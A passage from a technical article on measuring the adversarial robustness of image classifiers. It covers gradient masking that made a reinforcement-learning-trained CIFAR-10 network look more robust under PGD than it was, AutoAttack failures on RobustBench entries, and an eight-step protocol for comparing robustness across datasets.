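This bias matters more for claims about an attack, such as that one setting is better than another, than for claims about a model. If any setting within the budget fools the model on an image, the model fails on that image, which is why AutoAttack can count the successes of all its attacks. But trying ten settings on one dataset and only one on another gives the model on the second dataset an easier test.

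### A weak attack mistaken for a robust model

Zou and colleagues trained two small CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one in the ordinary way and one with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct guesses. Under a 250-step PGD attack, the ordinary network kept 5.0% accuracy and the reinforcement-learning network kept 55.8%. But the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy fell to 8.3% on images made to fool the ordinary one, so the direct attack had made it look at least 47 points more robust than it was. Under AutoAttack, the two networks' accuracies never differed by more than 1.3 points.

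The team explain that reinforcement learning left the network with small gradients that kept changing direction, so PGD made little progress. They conclude that this training hides adversarial examples from gradient attacks without removing them.

A comparison across datasets would have made the mistake harder to spot. On the 100-class version of ImageNet, PGD left the ordinary network with 5.7% accuracy and the defended one with 18.0%. The apparent benefit of the defence was therefore 12 points, down from 51 on CIFAR-10. This drop may only show that PGD failed less badly on the ImageNet images, but someone could easily conclude that the defence works less well on large images.

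AutoAttack can fail in the same way. One CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% once the evaluation included images made to fool the network the entry was built from. Another kept 18.50%, and 30 random restarts of Square Attack helped lower that to 7.40%. In the second case, a single run of Square Attack had already lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the white-box attacks had finished. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who can see the gradients should not do worse than one who sees only scores.

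### A reporting protocol

A study that compares robustness on two datasets can avoid most of these errors as follows:

1. Put resizing, cropping and normalisation inside the attacked model, and apply the budget to pixel values between 0 and 1 at a stated resolution. Then measure the changes in the finished images. If ε is 8/255 and no value in any image has moved by more than 1.8/255, the units are probably wrong.
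2. Plot robust accuracy against ε, from zero to the point where accuracy reaches zero, and use the same values of ε on both datasets. If accuracy levels off well above zero at very large budgets, suspect the attack before crediting the model.
3. Report a second norm, or at least the MSE of the successful changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) found an average gap of 23.5 points across ten CIFAR-10 models when it took the worst result over several norms, so robustness in one norm is a poor guide to the others.
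4. Test both an undefended and an adversarially trained network on each dataset. Repeating the ImageNet test with only ten classes would show how much of a difference comes from the number of labels.
5. Run the attack with the copied settings, then retune it on held-out images from the new dataset and run it again on the test images. The difference between the two runs is the cost of copying the settings. Allow the same number of tuning trials on both datasets.
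6. For black-box attacks, plot success against the number of queries, and use one definition of success throughout.
7. Give the number of images and the standard error, and use the same images for every attack on a dataset.
8. Add a score-based attack and images transferred from another network. If either beats the white-box attack, design a stronger attack for that model before comparing it with anything.

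If computing time is short, it makes sense to test fewer images rather than fewer perturbation budgets. Testing five budgets on 1,000 images each takes about as many attacks as testing one budget on 5,000. The standard error rises from about 0.7 to 1.6 points, which is small compared with the 26 points that Singh's model lost between 4/255 and 8/255.
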